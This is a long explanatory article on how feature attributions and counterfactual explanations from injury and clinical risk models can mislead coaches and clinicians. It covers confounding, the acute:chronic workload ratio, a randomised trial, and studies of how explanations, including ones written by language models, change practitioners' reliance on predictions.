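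The overall injury risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8% for low load and 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.1% for high load. A model trained only on load will therefore predict higher risk for low load, and a faithful SHAP list will show low load making a positive contribution. Yet higher load is associated with more injuries among both recovering players (15% versus 10%) and healthy players (4% versus 2%). Low load has the higher overall risk because medical staff give light training to players who are already at risk.

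A coach who trusts the list might move the low-load players to a high load and expect their risk to fall from 6.8% to 5.1%. If recovery is the only important difference between the groups, their risk would instead rise to 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 4% = 10.6%.

Giving the model each player's recovery status would solve the problem here. Recovery is a confounder because it affects both the training and the injuries, so a fair comparison of loads has to hold it constant. But adding inputs doesn't always help. Suppose high-speed running makes hamstrings sore, and sore hamstrings tear more easily. If soreness is an input, running's share of the score may be almost zero, even though less running would have prevented the soreness. The footballer's +0.40 could be too large, but it could also be too small, because running may have affected the player's sleep and readiness too.

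#### Runners who stretch

In *Associations between training behaviors and injuries in performance-oriented parkrunners*, Wu, Brooke-Wavell and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 570 people who took part in parkrun, a free weekly 5 km event, and trained with some interest in their times. Runners who stretched or did yoga were slightly more likely to report a leg injury in the past year. The researchers also trained eight types of model and used SHAP plots to see whether each factor raised or lowered the predicted risk. Doing no stretching or yoga lowered the predicted risk in all seven models that used this factor.

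Many of these runners had started exercising because they were injured. When the researchers excluded everyone who did strength or flexibility work to treat an old injury or prevent its return, the association disappeared. For stretching, the correlation reversed from +0.095 to −0.109.

The reversed figure doesn't show that stretching protects runners. The filter removed people with old injuries from the group that exercised but left them in the group that didn't, which makes exercise look better than it is. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that injuries may have led to the stretching, but their abstract still says the models suggest a benefit from "excluding stretching/yoga", advice the survey can't support.

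#### Injuries that nothing could prevent

Simulated data can make the problem clearer because its creators know what causes what. *Finding Pre-Injury Patterns in Triathletes from Lifestyle, Recovery and Load Dynamics Features* (Rossi and Rodrigues, 2025) simulated a year for 1,000 triathletes. The program first scheduled four to six injuries for each athlete, then worsened the athlete's sleep, resting heart rate and heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats) over the 7 to 14 days before each one.

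Models trained on this simulated data reached AUCs of up to 0.86, and measures of sleep and stress were among their most important inputs. But better sleep could not have prevented any of the scheduled injuries in the simulation, because the program added poor sleep as a sign that an injury was coming.

Rossi and Rodrigues designed the data this way so that injuries would have realistic warning signs, and they hope such signs will let real athletes act in time. That may be possible, because a real sign can be useful even if it doesn't cause the injury. A doctor who finds a fever, for example, looks for an infection. The right response to a sign is to look for whatever produced it, since changing the sign itself may achieve nothing.

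### The acute:chronic workload ratio

Many people in sport have already tried using a predictor, the acute:chronic workload ratio, to decide how athletes should train. The ratio divides an athlete's training load over the past week (the acute load) by their average weekly load over about four weeks (the chronic load). Coaches often measure load by multiplying the minutes of a session by the athlete's rating of its effort. A player who does 1,500 units a week for three weeks and then 2,100 in the fourth has a chronic load of 1,650 and a ratio of 1.27. The chronic load is meant to represent fitness and the acute load fatigue, so a high ratio is taken to mean that the athlete is doing more than they are prepared for.

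Hulin and colleagues proposed the ratio in 2014, and later articles presented a U-shaped curve with a "sweet spot" between 0.8 and 1.3, where injuries were supposed to be rarest. Many clubs began planning training around limits like these. Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play*, note that the ratio entered commercial athlete-monitoring software and an International Olympic Committee consensus statement.

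*Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio* (2020) points out that anyone who recommends changing a predictor to make an event less likely assumes that the predictor causes the event. An association between the ratio and injury is therefore not enough to justify using the ratio to plan training.

#### The statistical criticism

Impellizzeri and colleagues tested whether the chronic load contributes anything by reanalysing three seasons of data from 34 players at a top Italian club, with 1,919 weekly records and 70 non-contact injuries. Each increase of 1 in the ratio of acute to chronic load multiplied the odds of injury by 2.45 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.71).

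They then replaced every player's chronic load with the sample average, 1,510. This removed all information about how well prepared each player was, but the odds ratio was still 1.95. When they used random numbers of similar size and spread instead, it ranged from 1.16 to 2.07.

The size of an odds ratio also depends on the units. Dividing every acute load by 500 gave an odds ratio of 1.25, and dividing by 2,500 gave 3.02. The data and the fit of the model were the same. The second odds ratio is larger only because each unit represents five times as much training, and 1.25 to the fifth power is about 3.

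The ratio was also poor at identifying which players would get injured. Even on the data used to fit the models, its AUC was 0.574, compared with 0.544 for the acute load alone.

Impellizzeri and colleagues say their results disprove the theory behind the ratio, which is too strong a conclusion from 70 injuries at one club. One of their models estimated the separate effects of acute and chronic load, on a logarithmic scale, at +1.16 and −1.01. If risk depended on the ratio, the two effects would be equal in size and opposite in sign, as these nearly are. But the chronic estimate was so uncertain that it is also compatible with no effect. The data show that the ratio predicts injury poorly, but they don't settle whether preparation matters.

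*Training Load and Its Role in Injury Prevention, Part 2* (2020) also reports that the first two studies behind the U-shaped curve did not find a U shape, which appeared only after their results were combined with unpublished data. Critics asked the journal to retract the curve. The journal confirmed the errors but refused to retract the curve because it was meant as an illustration.

The article also describes a simulation by Bornn and colleagues, who generated 1,000 seasons in which injuries depended only on the demands of each day's training. By design, the ratio had no effect, yet common methods of analysis showed 6.8% more injuries outside the sweet spot in football and 10.5% more in American football. Training follows a weekly schedule, so the ratio partly predicts how hard the next session will be. The false association disappeared when the researchers accounted for the type of training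 day.

#### What its defenders say

Ding, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports*, offer a qualified defence of the ratio. They reviewed 41 studies and combined the results of 16, with 797 athletes in total. Higher ratios were associated with more injuries, and the effect was small to moderate, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.9. They recommend using the ratio as one piece of context among several, never as a causal or predictive model on its own.

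The detailed results are less supportive than the average. The studies disagreed widely, and the association was almost zero for injuries that made athletes miss training or matches, though with a wide margin of error. The overall association was as strong for contact injuries as for non-contact ones. If the ratio mainly measured how well prepared a player's muscles were, we would expect a weaker association with contact injuries. One possible explanation is that players with a high acute load spend more time on the pitch.

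Ding and colleagues also raise the possibility of reverse causation. An athlete who feels the first signs of an injury may train less before anyone diagnoses it, which changes the ratio. They accept that their evidence can't show that lowering the ratio would reduce injuries.

Other supporters make a practical argument. *Is Cumulative Load Associated with Injuries in Youth Team Sport?*, a systematic review, found some evidence linking load to injury and recommends pragmatic load management for young players even though the studies are weak. That is reasonable for a young player who trains with several teams that don't coordinate, but it doesn't give a coach a target load.

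#### The trial

In *Does load management using the acute:chronic workload ratio prevent health problems?*, Dalen-Lorentsen, Bjørneboe and colleagues (2020) tested the instruction to manage training load using this ratio. They randomly assigned 34 elite Norwegian youth football teams, with 482 players of both sexes, to two groups for a ten-month season. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that whole teams were assigned together, which kept teammates from following different plans.

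Coaches of 18 teams planned each player's week with software that calculated the ratio in advance. It warned them if the plan would take a player's ratio below 0.8 or above 1.5, and suggested increasing or reducing training. Coaches of the other 16 teams planned as usual. Once a month, all players reported any injury, illness or other health problem from the past seven days.

| Average share of players reporting | Ratio group | Usual planning | Relative risk (95% interval) |
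|---|---|---|---|
| Any health problem | 65.7% | 63.8% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.12) |
| A substantial health problem | 31.1% | 35.3% | 0.88 (0.72 to 1.06) |

Based on the first row, a reduction of more than about 9% in all health problems is unlikely. The second row is less clear, because the data fit anything from a 28% reduction to a 6% increase in substantial problems.

The trial had several weaknesses. Nine teams withdrew soon after being randomly assigned to a group. Seven of them were from the ratio group, and four of those wanted to be in the comparison group. The researchers had calculated that they needed 760 players, but could analyse only 394. Five coaches said they had used the software every week, and nobody recorded how often its warnings changed a session. When a player forgot to report a session, the software counted it as no training, which made the ratio too low and could have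 prompted the coach to add work.

The trial shows that adding the ratio to ordinary coaching didn't noticeably help. It doesn't show that load is harmless, because the comparison teams also managed their players' load in their own way. Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues advise coaches to keep managing load, mainly to improve performance.

The footballer's coach has even less evidence to act on, because the trial did not test cutting high-speed running. According to *Injury incidence in male elite youth football players*, no study had yet proved that training load of any kind causes injuries. It describes a small study of youth players in which greater total distance was associated with more overuse injuries, but more high-speed running was not.

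### Changing the score without changing the outcome

Counterfactual explanations can mislead even more easily than SHAP lists because they sound like advice. Computer scientists use the term algorithmic recourse for recommendations that tell people how to get a better result from a model. Much of the early work was about loans, where a rejected applicant might learn that a higher income would have changed the bank's decision.

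The simplest methods change one input and keep the others fixed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that this poorly describes what happens when people act, because one change often leads to others. If less running also helped the footballer sleep well, the score would lose both contributions, +0.40 and +0.25, and fall to 6.7%. To predict this, the software would need both the risk model and a causal model of how running affects sleep.

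Correctly predicting how a change in training or treatment would alter the risk score is not enough to justify the change. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) distinguishes acceptance (getting the desired result from the model) from improvement (changing the outcome the model is meant to predict), and argues that recommendations should aim for improvement.

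Suppose the footballer sleeps badly again but reports a good night. The score loses the +0.25 for poor sleep and falls from 12% to 9.6%, but the hamstring has not changed. The false report may do harm if the coach keeps a hard session because of the lower score.

Now suppose the player takes a sleeping pill, sleeps better and reports this honestly. The model again gives 9.6%, because it uses only the answer to the sleep question. If tiredness was making the injury more likely, the actual risk may fall too. But if pain from an early strain was keeping the player awake, the pill removes that warning sign without treating the strain.

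Hospital scores have the same weakness. Giving a patient oxygen can be essential, and it raises their oxygen saturation, but it doesn't cure the pneumonia that lowered the saturation. NEWS2 adds two points when a patient is receiving extra oxygen, so the treatment doesn't make the patient look well. An injury model could similarly record painkillers and modified training.

### From attribution to advice in recent studies

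Researchers often move from a list of factors to advice without testing the step in between. Three recent studies do this in different ways.

#### A forecast for footballers

Catterall and colleagues write that without explanations, "coaches cannot identify the causes of increased injury risk". This suggests that the explanations do identify causes. They propose responding to high stress, among other adjustments. But they used past records and did not change any player's stress or running to see what would happen.

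Some of their other findings show why acting on an explanation is risky. The time of day of training was more important than they expected, and they suggest that it may reflect the type of session. If so, a club that moved its hard sessions from the morning to the afternoon would change players' scores but not their risk of injury. Unanswered questionnaires may predict injury because players stop answering when they sense one coming. In that case, staff could lower these players' scores by getting them to fill in the forms, but this wouldn't prevent the injuries.

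The workload ratio was one of the model's inputs but contributed little. The researchers think the model's 21-day window may have hidden its effect. Either way, the size of a factor's contribution doesn't prove whether it does damage.

#### Rehabilitation after a knee operation

Greenberg, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Rehabilitation After Youth Anterior Cruciate Ligament Reconstruction*, come closer to a treatment plan. The anterior cruciate ligament helps stabilise the knee, and young athletes who have had it rebuilt often injure it again or injure the other knee. The researchers used records of 786 patients with an average age of 15, 18.8% of whom had a second injury.

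The model uses 33 predictors. Two surgeons and a physiotherapist classed 23 of these as modifiable and rated how easy each would be to change. The software shows a risk from 0 to 10 and ranks the patient's modifiable factors. As the patient deals with each factor, its effect "would be subtracted from the patient's risk profile", and the model recalculates the risk.

That subtraction assumes each factor causes exactly as much risk as the model assigns to it. The study did not test this by treating any of the factors, and its label "modifiable" means only that the three clinicians thought a factor could change.

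Twenty of the 23 modifiable factors come from strength and hop tests, several of which compare the operated leg with the other one. If the operated leg produces 80 units of force and the other leg 100, symmetry is 80%. If the other leg then weakens to 90 during months of light activity, symmetry rises to 89% even though the operated leg is no stronger. Practising the hop test could also improve the result without making the knee safer.

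The best-performing model was naïve Bayes, which treats the predictors as independent among patients with the same outcome. Several measures of thigh strength overlap heavily, so the model can count the same weakness more than once. The list of predictors also includes the time from surgery to the second injury, which nobody can know in advance. If the final model used it, the reported sensitivity of 94% is too high.

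The aim is still good. Strength training has other benefits for these patients, and a physiotherapist can reasonably use the ranking to decide what to examine first. Greenberg and colleagues call the work preliminary and want to test it on new patients. Until then, the software shouldn't show a 15-year-old an estimate of how much a stronger thigh has made the knee safer.

#### Corrections for exercises

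In *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2026) worked on a task where counterfactuals are easier to justify. Thirty-one patients with knee problems did squats, seated knee extensions and walking exercises, each one correctly and in two incorrect ways that physiotherapists had defined. Eight motion sensors on the legs recorded 48 signals. A neural network learned to recognise the exercise and whether the patient had done it correctly.

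For an incorrect repetition, the method finds the most similar correct one in the data. It blends parts of that recording into the patient's until the network labels the result correct. To keep the explanation short, it favours changes to a few groups of signals, each representing one type of movement at one muscle. It succeeded in 94.7% of 150 test cases and changed an average of 8.2 of the 16 groups, while an earlier method succeeded in 90.0% and changed an average of 11.2.

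In this case, the label describes the movement itself. A patient who really moves correctly has improved what the model measures, so a change the model accepts is closer to a real improvement than it is for injury risk. The model can't show whether correct squats help the knee recover.

The altered signals are also hard to turn into instructions. Eight groups are too many to think about during a squat, and a patient can't change the motion of the thigh without affecting the lower leg. Chukwu and colleagues interpret some of the changes as advice to use the hamstrings less. But the model used only motion-sensor data, although the dataset also included measurements of the muscles' electrical activity. A motion sensor strapped over the hamstring measures how the thigh moved, which may not reflect what the muscle was doing. Chukwu and colleagues plan studies with physiotherapists and patients,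 including studies of recovery.

### Four questions for each factor

Before acting on a factor, a practitioner should be able to answer four questions about it.

**Can anyone change the risk factor?** The answer should name an action and a person, such as "the coach replaces six sprints with passing practice". "Reduce load" is too vague, because a shorter session and an easier one may have different effects. A factor that can't be changed can still suggest a useful check. If a player injured a hamstring last season, for example, the physiotherapist can test whether the muscle has regained its strength.

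The best causal evidence for a change in training or treatment is a randomised trial of the same change in similar people. The next best is a study that compares people who did and did not make the change, and adjusts for factors that influenced whether they made it. The researchers should have chosen those factors from knowledge of the sport or disease before looking at the results. A SHAP value, a counterfactual or a high place in a ranking is not causal evidence.

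Practitioners need evidence from people similar to their patient or athlete because results from one group don't always apply to another. Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues note that several exercise programmes have prevented injuries in football, but Wu and colleagues report that reviews of such programmes in endurance runners found no clear benefit, except perhaps when someone supervised the exercises.

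**How large is the effect?** Doctors already have a good way to combine a risk score with a treatment effect. They may estimate a patient's risk with QRISK, but they take the benefit of a statin from statin trials, not from cholesterol's weight in QRISK. Multiplying the risk by the relative reduction from the trials gives the expected benefit, assuming the relative reduction is the same at every level of risk.

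For the footballer, the naive calculation uses the fall from 12% to 8.4%, a 30% reduction. The table compares the threshold rule's results for this reduction and for an effect of 10%, again with 20 days lost to an injury and 0.3 days lost to a lighter session.

| | 30% reduction, from the list | 10% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 5% | 15% |
| Days saved at a risk of 12% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
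| Days lost to lighter training | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Balance | +0.42 | −0.06 |

The coach who believes the list would cut the running and expect to gain almost half a day. If the true reduction is 10%, that decision loses a little time instead. The error would also affect other players in the squad, because a risk threshold of 5% would justify lighter training for many more of them. For a player at 6% risk, lighter training would result in a net loss of 0.18 days.

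A range shows the uncertainty in the threshold better than a single figure. If the club used the trial's result for substantial health problems, a 12% reduction, as a very rough guide, the threshold would be 12.5%, just above the player's score. At the most favourable end of the interval, a 28% reduction, it would be 5.4%. At the other end, planning by the ratio increases health problems, so no risk score would justify it. The trial tested a different action and counted illnesses as well as injuries, so even this range is probably too narrow for the footballer.

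A change in training or treatment can have effects beyond the predicted risk. Less sprinting today may leave the player unprepared for Saturday's match, and a teammate may have to do the running instead. It may also contribute to an injury two weeks later, which a model that predicts only seven days ahead would miss. Reducing load can even raise the workload ratio later. A player who trains at half the usual load for two weeks and then returns to normal has a ratio of 1.33 after the first normal week, above the sweet spot, instead of the usual 1.0. In a hospital, a new drug may affect another illness or interact with other treatment.

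The answers for the footballer look like this:

| Factor | Can anyone change it? | Causal evidence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamstring injury last season | No, but staff can treat any remaining weakness | Trials support some exercise programmes | Test the hamstring and check that the player still does the exercises |
| More high-speed running than usual | Yes, the coach can | Mixed associations, and no trial of this change here | Find out why it rose |
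| Poor sleep | Partly, mostly by the player | Unclear, as it may be a sign of pain or stress | Ask what is disturbing it |
| Age | No | Not applicable | None |
| Good self-rated readiness | The player can change the answer | None for changing the answer | Accept it, and never press for a better one |

The best-supported response is to a factor that nobody can change. If a screen hid fixed factors because they are not "actionable", practitioners would lose the best reason to look at the hamstring.

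### When the evidence is missing

For many factors in sport, the second question has no good answer. The score can still help practitioners decide whom to examine, even when the list of factors can't guide treatment. An examination takes little time and was worthwhile for this player on the earlier assumptions. If the physiotherapist finds pain or weakness, that finding is a much better reason to change the session than the +0.40. A nurse who gets an unexpected sepsis alert can likewise see the patient, repeat the measurements and look for an infection before anyone tries to correct a number on the list.

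Staff can also fill the gaps in the data by asking the player the three unanswered questions, checking the GPS record for errors, and finding out whether the extra running came from a match, a new drill or a catch-up session. Any of these checks might explain the score by tomorrow morning.

Learning the effect of less running takes far longer. A club could randomly assign some high-risk players to a lighter session, if the players agree and the staff don't know which session is better. If these players have a 12% risk and lighter sessions reduce it by a fifth, a trial would need about 5,200 player-weeks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5.4 alarms a week over a 40-week season, one club would need 24 years, so leagues would have to run such trials together.

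In the meantime, the coach can look for a less disruptive change. Moving the sprints to later in the week might set the player back by the equivalent of 0.05 days instead of 0.3, and would then be worthwhile at a risk of 2.5% even if it prevented only 10% of injuries. However small the disruption, the coach needs some reason to expect the change to help, because postponing sprints until just before a match could raise the risk for a player who is underprepared for sprinting.

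Before tomorrow's session, the physiotherapist should examine the hamstring and ask about the poor sleep, and the coach should find out where the extra running came from. If they find nothing, the list alone is not a good reason to cut the sprints.

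## Presenting the explanation and testing how practitioners respond

A coach who sees the list of factors on a screen every morning may cut the footballer's sprints anyway. The display affects how likely that is. Researchers test displays by asking practitioners for a judgement, showing them a model's advice with or without an explanation, and asking again.

### Measuring the response

The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

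weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the physiotherapist thinks the footballer's risk is 5%, sees the score of 12% and changes the estimate to 9%. The weight of advice is (9 − 5) ÷ (12 − 5), or 0.57, so the physiotherapist moved just over halfway to the score. The weight is 0 if the physiotherapist ignores the score, 1 if they adopt it, negative if they move away from it and above 1 if they go past it.

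The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A physiotherapist who goes from 11% to 13% scores 2, although the estimate hardly changed. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image, and left out cases where the first estimate was within a week of the model's.

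Weight of advice measures reliance. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, for example by asking how strongly people agree with "I trust the algorithm".

Neither measure shows whether following the advice was a good idea. For a diagnosis, researchers can count how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. For a numerical estimate, it is harder to decide what counts as wrong. Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's estimate with the clinician's first estimate. If the model's is closer to the truth, moving towards it is appropriate reliance and not moving is under-reliance. If the model's is further from the truth, moving towards it is over-reliance.

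This rule classifies a change by its direction, not by the accuracy of the final estimate. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the clinician says 28 and the model says 33. If the clinician then correctly settles on 30, the change still counts as over-reliance, because the model's estimate was further off than the clinician's first one.

Nobody can observe a player's true injury risk in a single week, so testers can't compare a risk score with it directly. One option is to collect many estimates from a physiotherapist and see whether their Brier score improves after the physiotherapist sees the model's estimates. Another is to alter some of the model's scores deliberately, so that the testers know which ones are wrong.

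### Why acceptance is a poor target

Suppose doctors see two displays of the same model, which gives the right advice for 80 of 100 patients. A doctor who rejects the advice makes the correct decision exactly when the advice is wrong.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Total acceptance | 94% | 80% |
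| Correct decisions | 78 | 84 |

Doctors accept A's advice more often, but B leads to six more correct decisions. If the test had included only correct advice, A would have looked better.

The best experiment on the wording of explanations measured acceptance. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients awaiting surgery, before and after seeing a model's recommendation. The recommendation appeared alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Each display came with six short cases, and the order of the displays varied.

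| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability, all participants (0 to 100) | 60 | 69 | 73 |

Trust rose in the same order, for example from 24.6 to 28.7 to 30.6 points among faculty, the senior doctors. Faculty gave the least weight to the result when it came without reasons, and changed the most when they got reasons. Doctors in surgical departments hardly responded, with weights of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In emergency departments, the weight nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83.

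These results can't show that the explanations led to better decisions. The formula for weight of advice does not include the right answer, so a doctor who abandons a good plan for a bad recommendation raises the average as much as one who corrects a mistake. The results also can't show whether the interpretation would have worked as well without the chart, because the third display contained everything in the second.

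### Agreement with wrong predictions

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each reviewed ten real Covid-19 patients. A model predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. The study deliberately included five wrong predictions among the ten, and the clinicians knew that some would be wrong.

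On average, participants agreed with 86% of the predictions, or 8.6 out of ten. Five of the ten were wrong, so even if participants accepted all five correct predictions, they also accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the wrong ones (72%).

Bergomi and colleagues showed the clinicians three explanations for each patient: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted around the patient's case, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the inputs and outcome depend on each other. The clinicians rated how easy each explanation was to understand (understandability) and how much it helped them make a proper decision (actionability). The two ratings generally rose together, with an overall correlation above 0.45, but the correlation was weak for the decision tree among emergency doctors and less experienced clinicians.

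Ratings of actionability need careful interpretation, because an explanation that is easy to follow may feel useful, and clinicians gave these ratings while agreeing with most of the wrong predictions. Whether an explanation is actionable in the strict sense depends on what happens to the patient, which ratings cannot measure.

Still, the 86% doesn't prove that explanations caused over-reliance. Every case came with all three explanations, so there was no comparison without them, and nobody recorded what the clinicians thought before seeing the prediction. The cases with correct predictions all came first, which may have built trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient, and some of these cases were probably borderline. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the test spent enough time on the cases with wrong predictions, yet both agreed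 with 90% of the predictions overall.

### Confidence can rise without accuracy

Nicolson and colleagues came closer to isolating the explanation's effect. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with an explanation that matched parts of the image to similar parts of earlier scans.

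| Average | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimate clearly helped. The only statistically significant change between the second and third stages was a rise in confidence, which may be partly because people were doing the task for the third time.

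Individual results varied widely around these averages. With the explanation, six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The participant whose agreement fell said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about people beforehand predicted who would find them helpful.

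Ten participants are too few to settle whether explanations help on average. Their individual changes are compatible with an average effect anywhere from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. The participants normally date a fetus by measuring it, so none was trained to do it by eye.

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis also differ on whether explanations improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that located the features dermatologists already look for. Among 116 participants, these explanations increased trust and confidence but not accuracy, compared with the same support without explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 percentage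 points over predictions alone.

A gain of this size depends on the model being good, as Jabbour and colleagues showed in a 2023 experiment published in JAMA. Hospital clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided.

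Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points, and that adding explanations increased the gain to 4.4 points. When the researchers showed clinicians a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell significantly even with explanations.

### Explanations written by language models

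Suppliers can now use a language model to turn any prediction into fluent sentences. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such text with other displays in two experiments, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In the first, 623 members of the public each judged whether the moles in 12 images were melanomas. The AI was wrong about two of the 12. Its prediction came with a confidence level, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V.

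| Change in accuracy, percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text had the best overall result because the AI was right 83% of the time. If people had reacted in the same way to a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, the text would have done worse than the bare prediction. (The differences in overall accuracy between displays may be chance, but the larger loss from text when the AI was wrong was significant.)

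GPT-4V wrote reasons for predictions that another model had already made, even when those predictions were wrong. It rarely invented features, but it described ambiguous ones as if they fitted the prediction. For one harmless mole that the first model had classified as a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This explanation was plausible but not faithful, because it justified the answer without describing how the first model reached it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that users often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

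In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI support raised this by about 21 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most, at 25.8 points, and the text from a language model helped least, at 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. With the text, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI.

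Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because wrong predictions barely lowered their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians were right 11.5% of the time, which left little room for a drop, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change accuracy. Better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

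When people see the AI's answer may matter too. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the rest saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians who got language-model text, seeing the AI's answer first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) are more positive about text explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each, with no help or with one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and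 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30% of cases if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and in 25% to 31% if they saw only the diagnosis. These figures only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch errors. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained mistakes, 94% still followed the diagnosis, so they seem to have judged it more than the reasoning.

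GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% compared with 75%. The advantage for radiologists remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because five named options made the list look complete.

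### Who gets misled

The evidence that experience protects people is mixed, so a club can't rely on seniority alone to decide who gets detailed explanations and who gets simpler ones. Xu and colleagues' results for physicians and students suggested that experience does protect people. In Pavia, however, agreement with the predictions rose with years of experience, and was lowest, at 70% to 80%, among the three clinicians who were familiar with AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the benefit of explanations did not correlate with experience.

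*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which marks on X-rays helped emergency and internal medicine doctors but not radiologists. A display therefore needs testing on the people who will use it, and knowing their job titles is a poor substitute for that testing.

The evidence is thin even for doctors. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 clinical studies, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence, but often added mental effort and didn't match how clinicians reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies of trust up to March 2023. The nine that gave a sample size had 2 to 295 participants, with a median of 31. Explanations increased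 trust in five of the ten studies, had no clear effect in three, and could do either in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

All the experiments above involved clinicians, students or the public. None of the sports studies discussed earlier tested whether different explanations of an injury score change what a coach or physiotherapist decides, and it is unclear whether any other study has. The clinical results may not apply to sport, because a coach who rests a player never finds out whether that player would have been injured.

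### Choosing a format

The two clinicians who thought aloud in Pavia spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on the decision tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the slower tree may encourage more critical thought. The emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts used in that department. Several participants in the study by Haas and colleagues didn't understand the axis of the SHAP chart until someone explained it. The label "Raised the score, compared with this player's usual week" is clearer than "SHAP value", but it is accurate only if the usual week is the baseline.

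A short text can explain what a chart leaves out, such as what a value means for this patient. The blood product experiment suggests that the text may also be the most persuasive part of the screen, so a physiotherapist or doctor should approve every sentence in it. For an injury score, a few fixed sentences with gaps for the player's values are enough. These can be worded in advance to report that the player ran more than usual without claiming that this caused the risk.

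A trend needs less interpretation than either, because it shows the player's own numbers over several weeks. Practitioners often ask for trends, but none of these experiments tested whether seeing them improves decisions. Trends also make some errors easier to see, such as distance that suddenly doubles on a rest day because the GPS unit was in a car.

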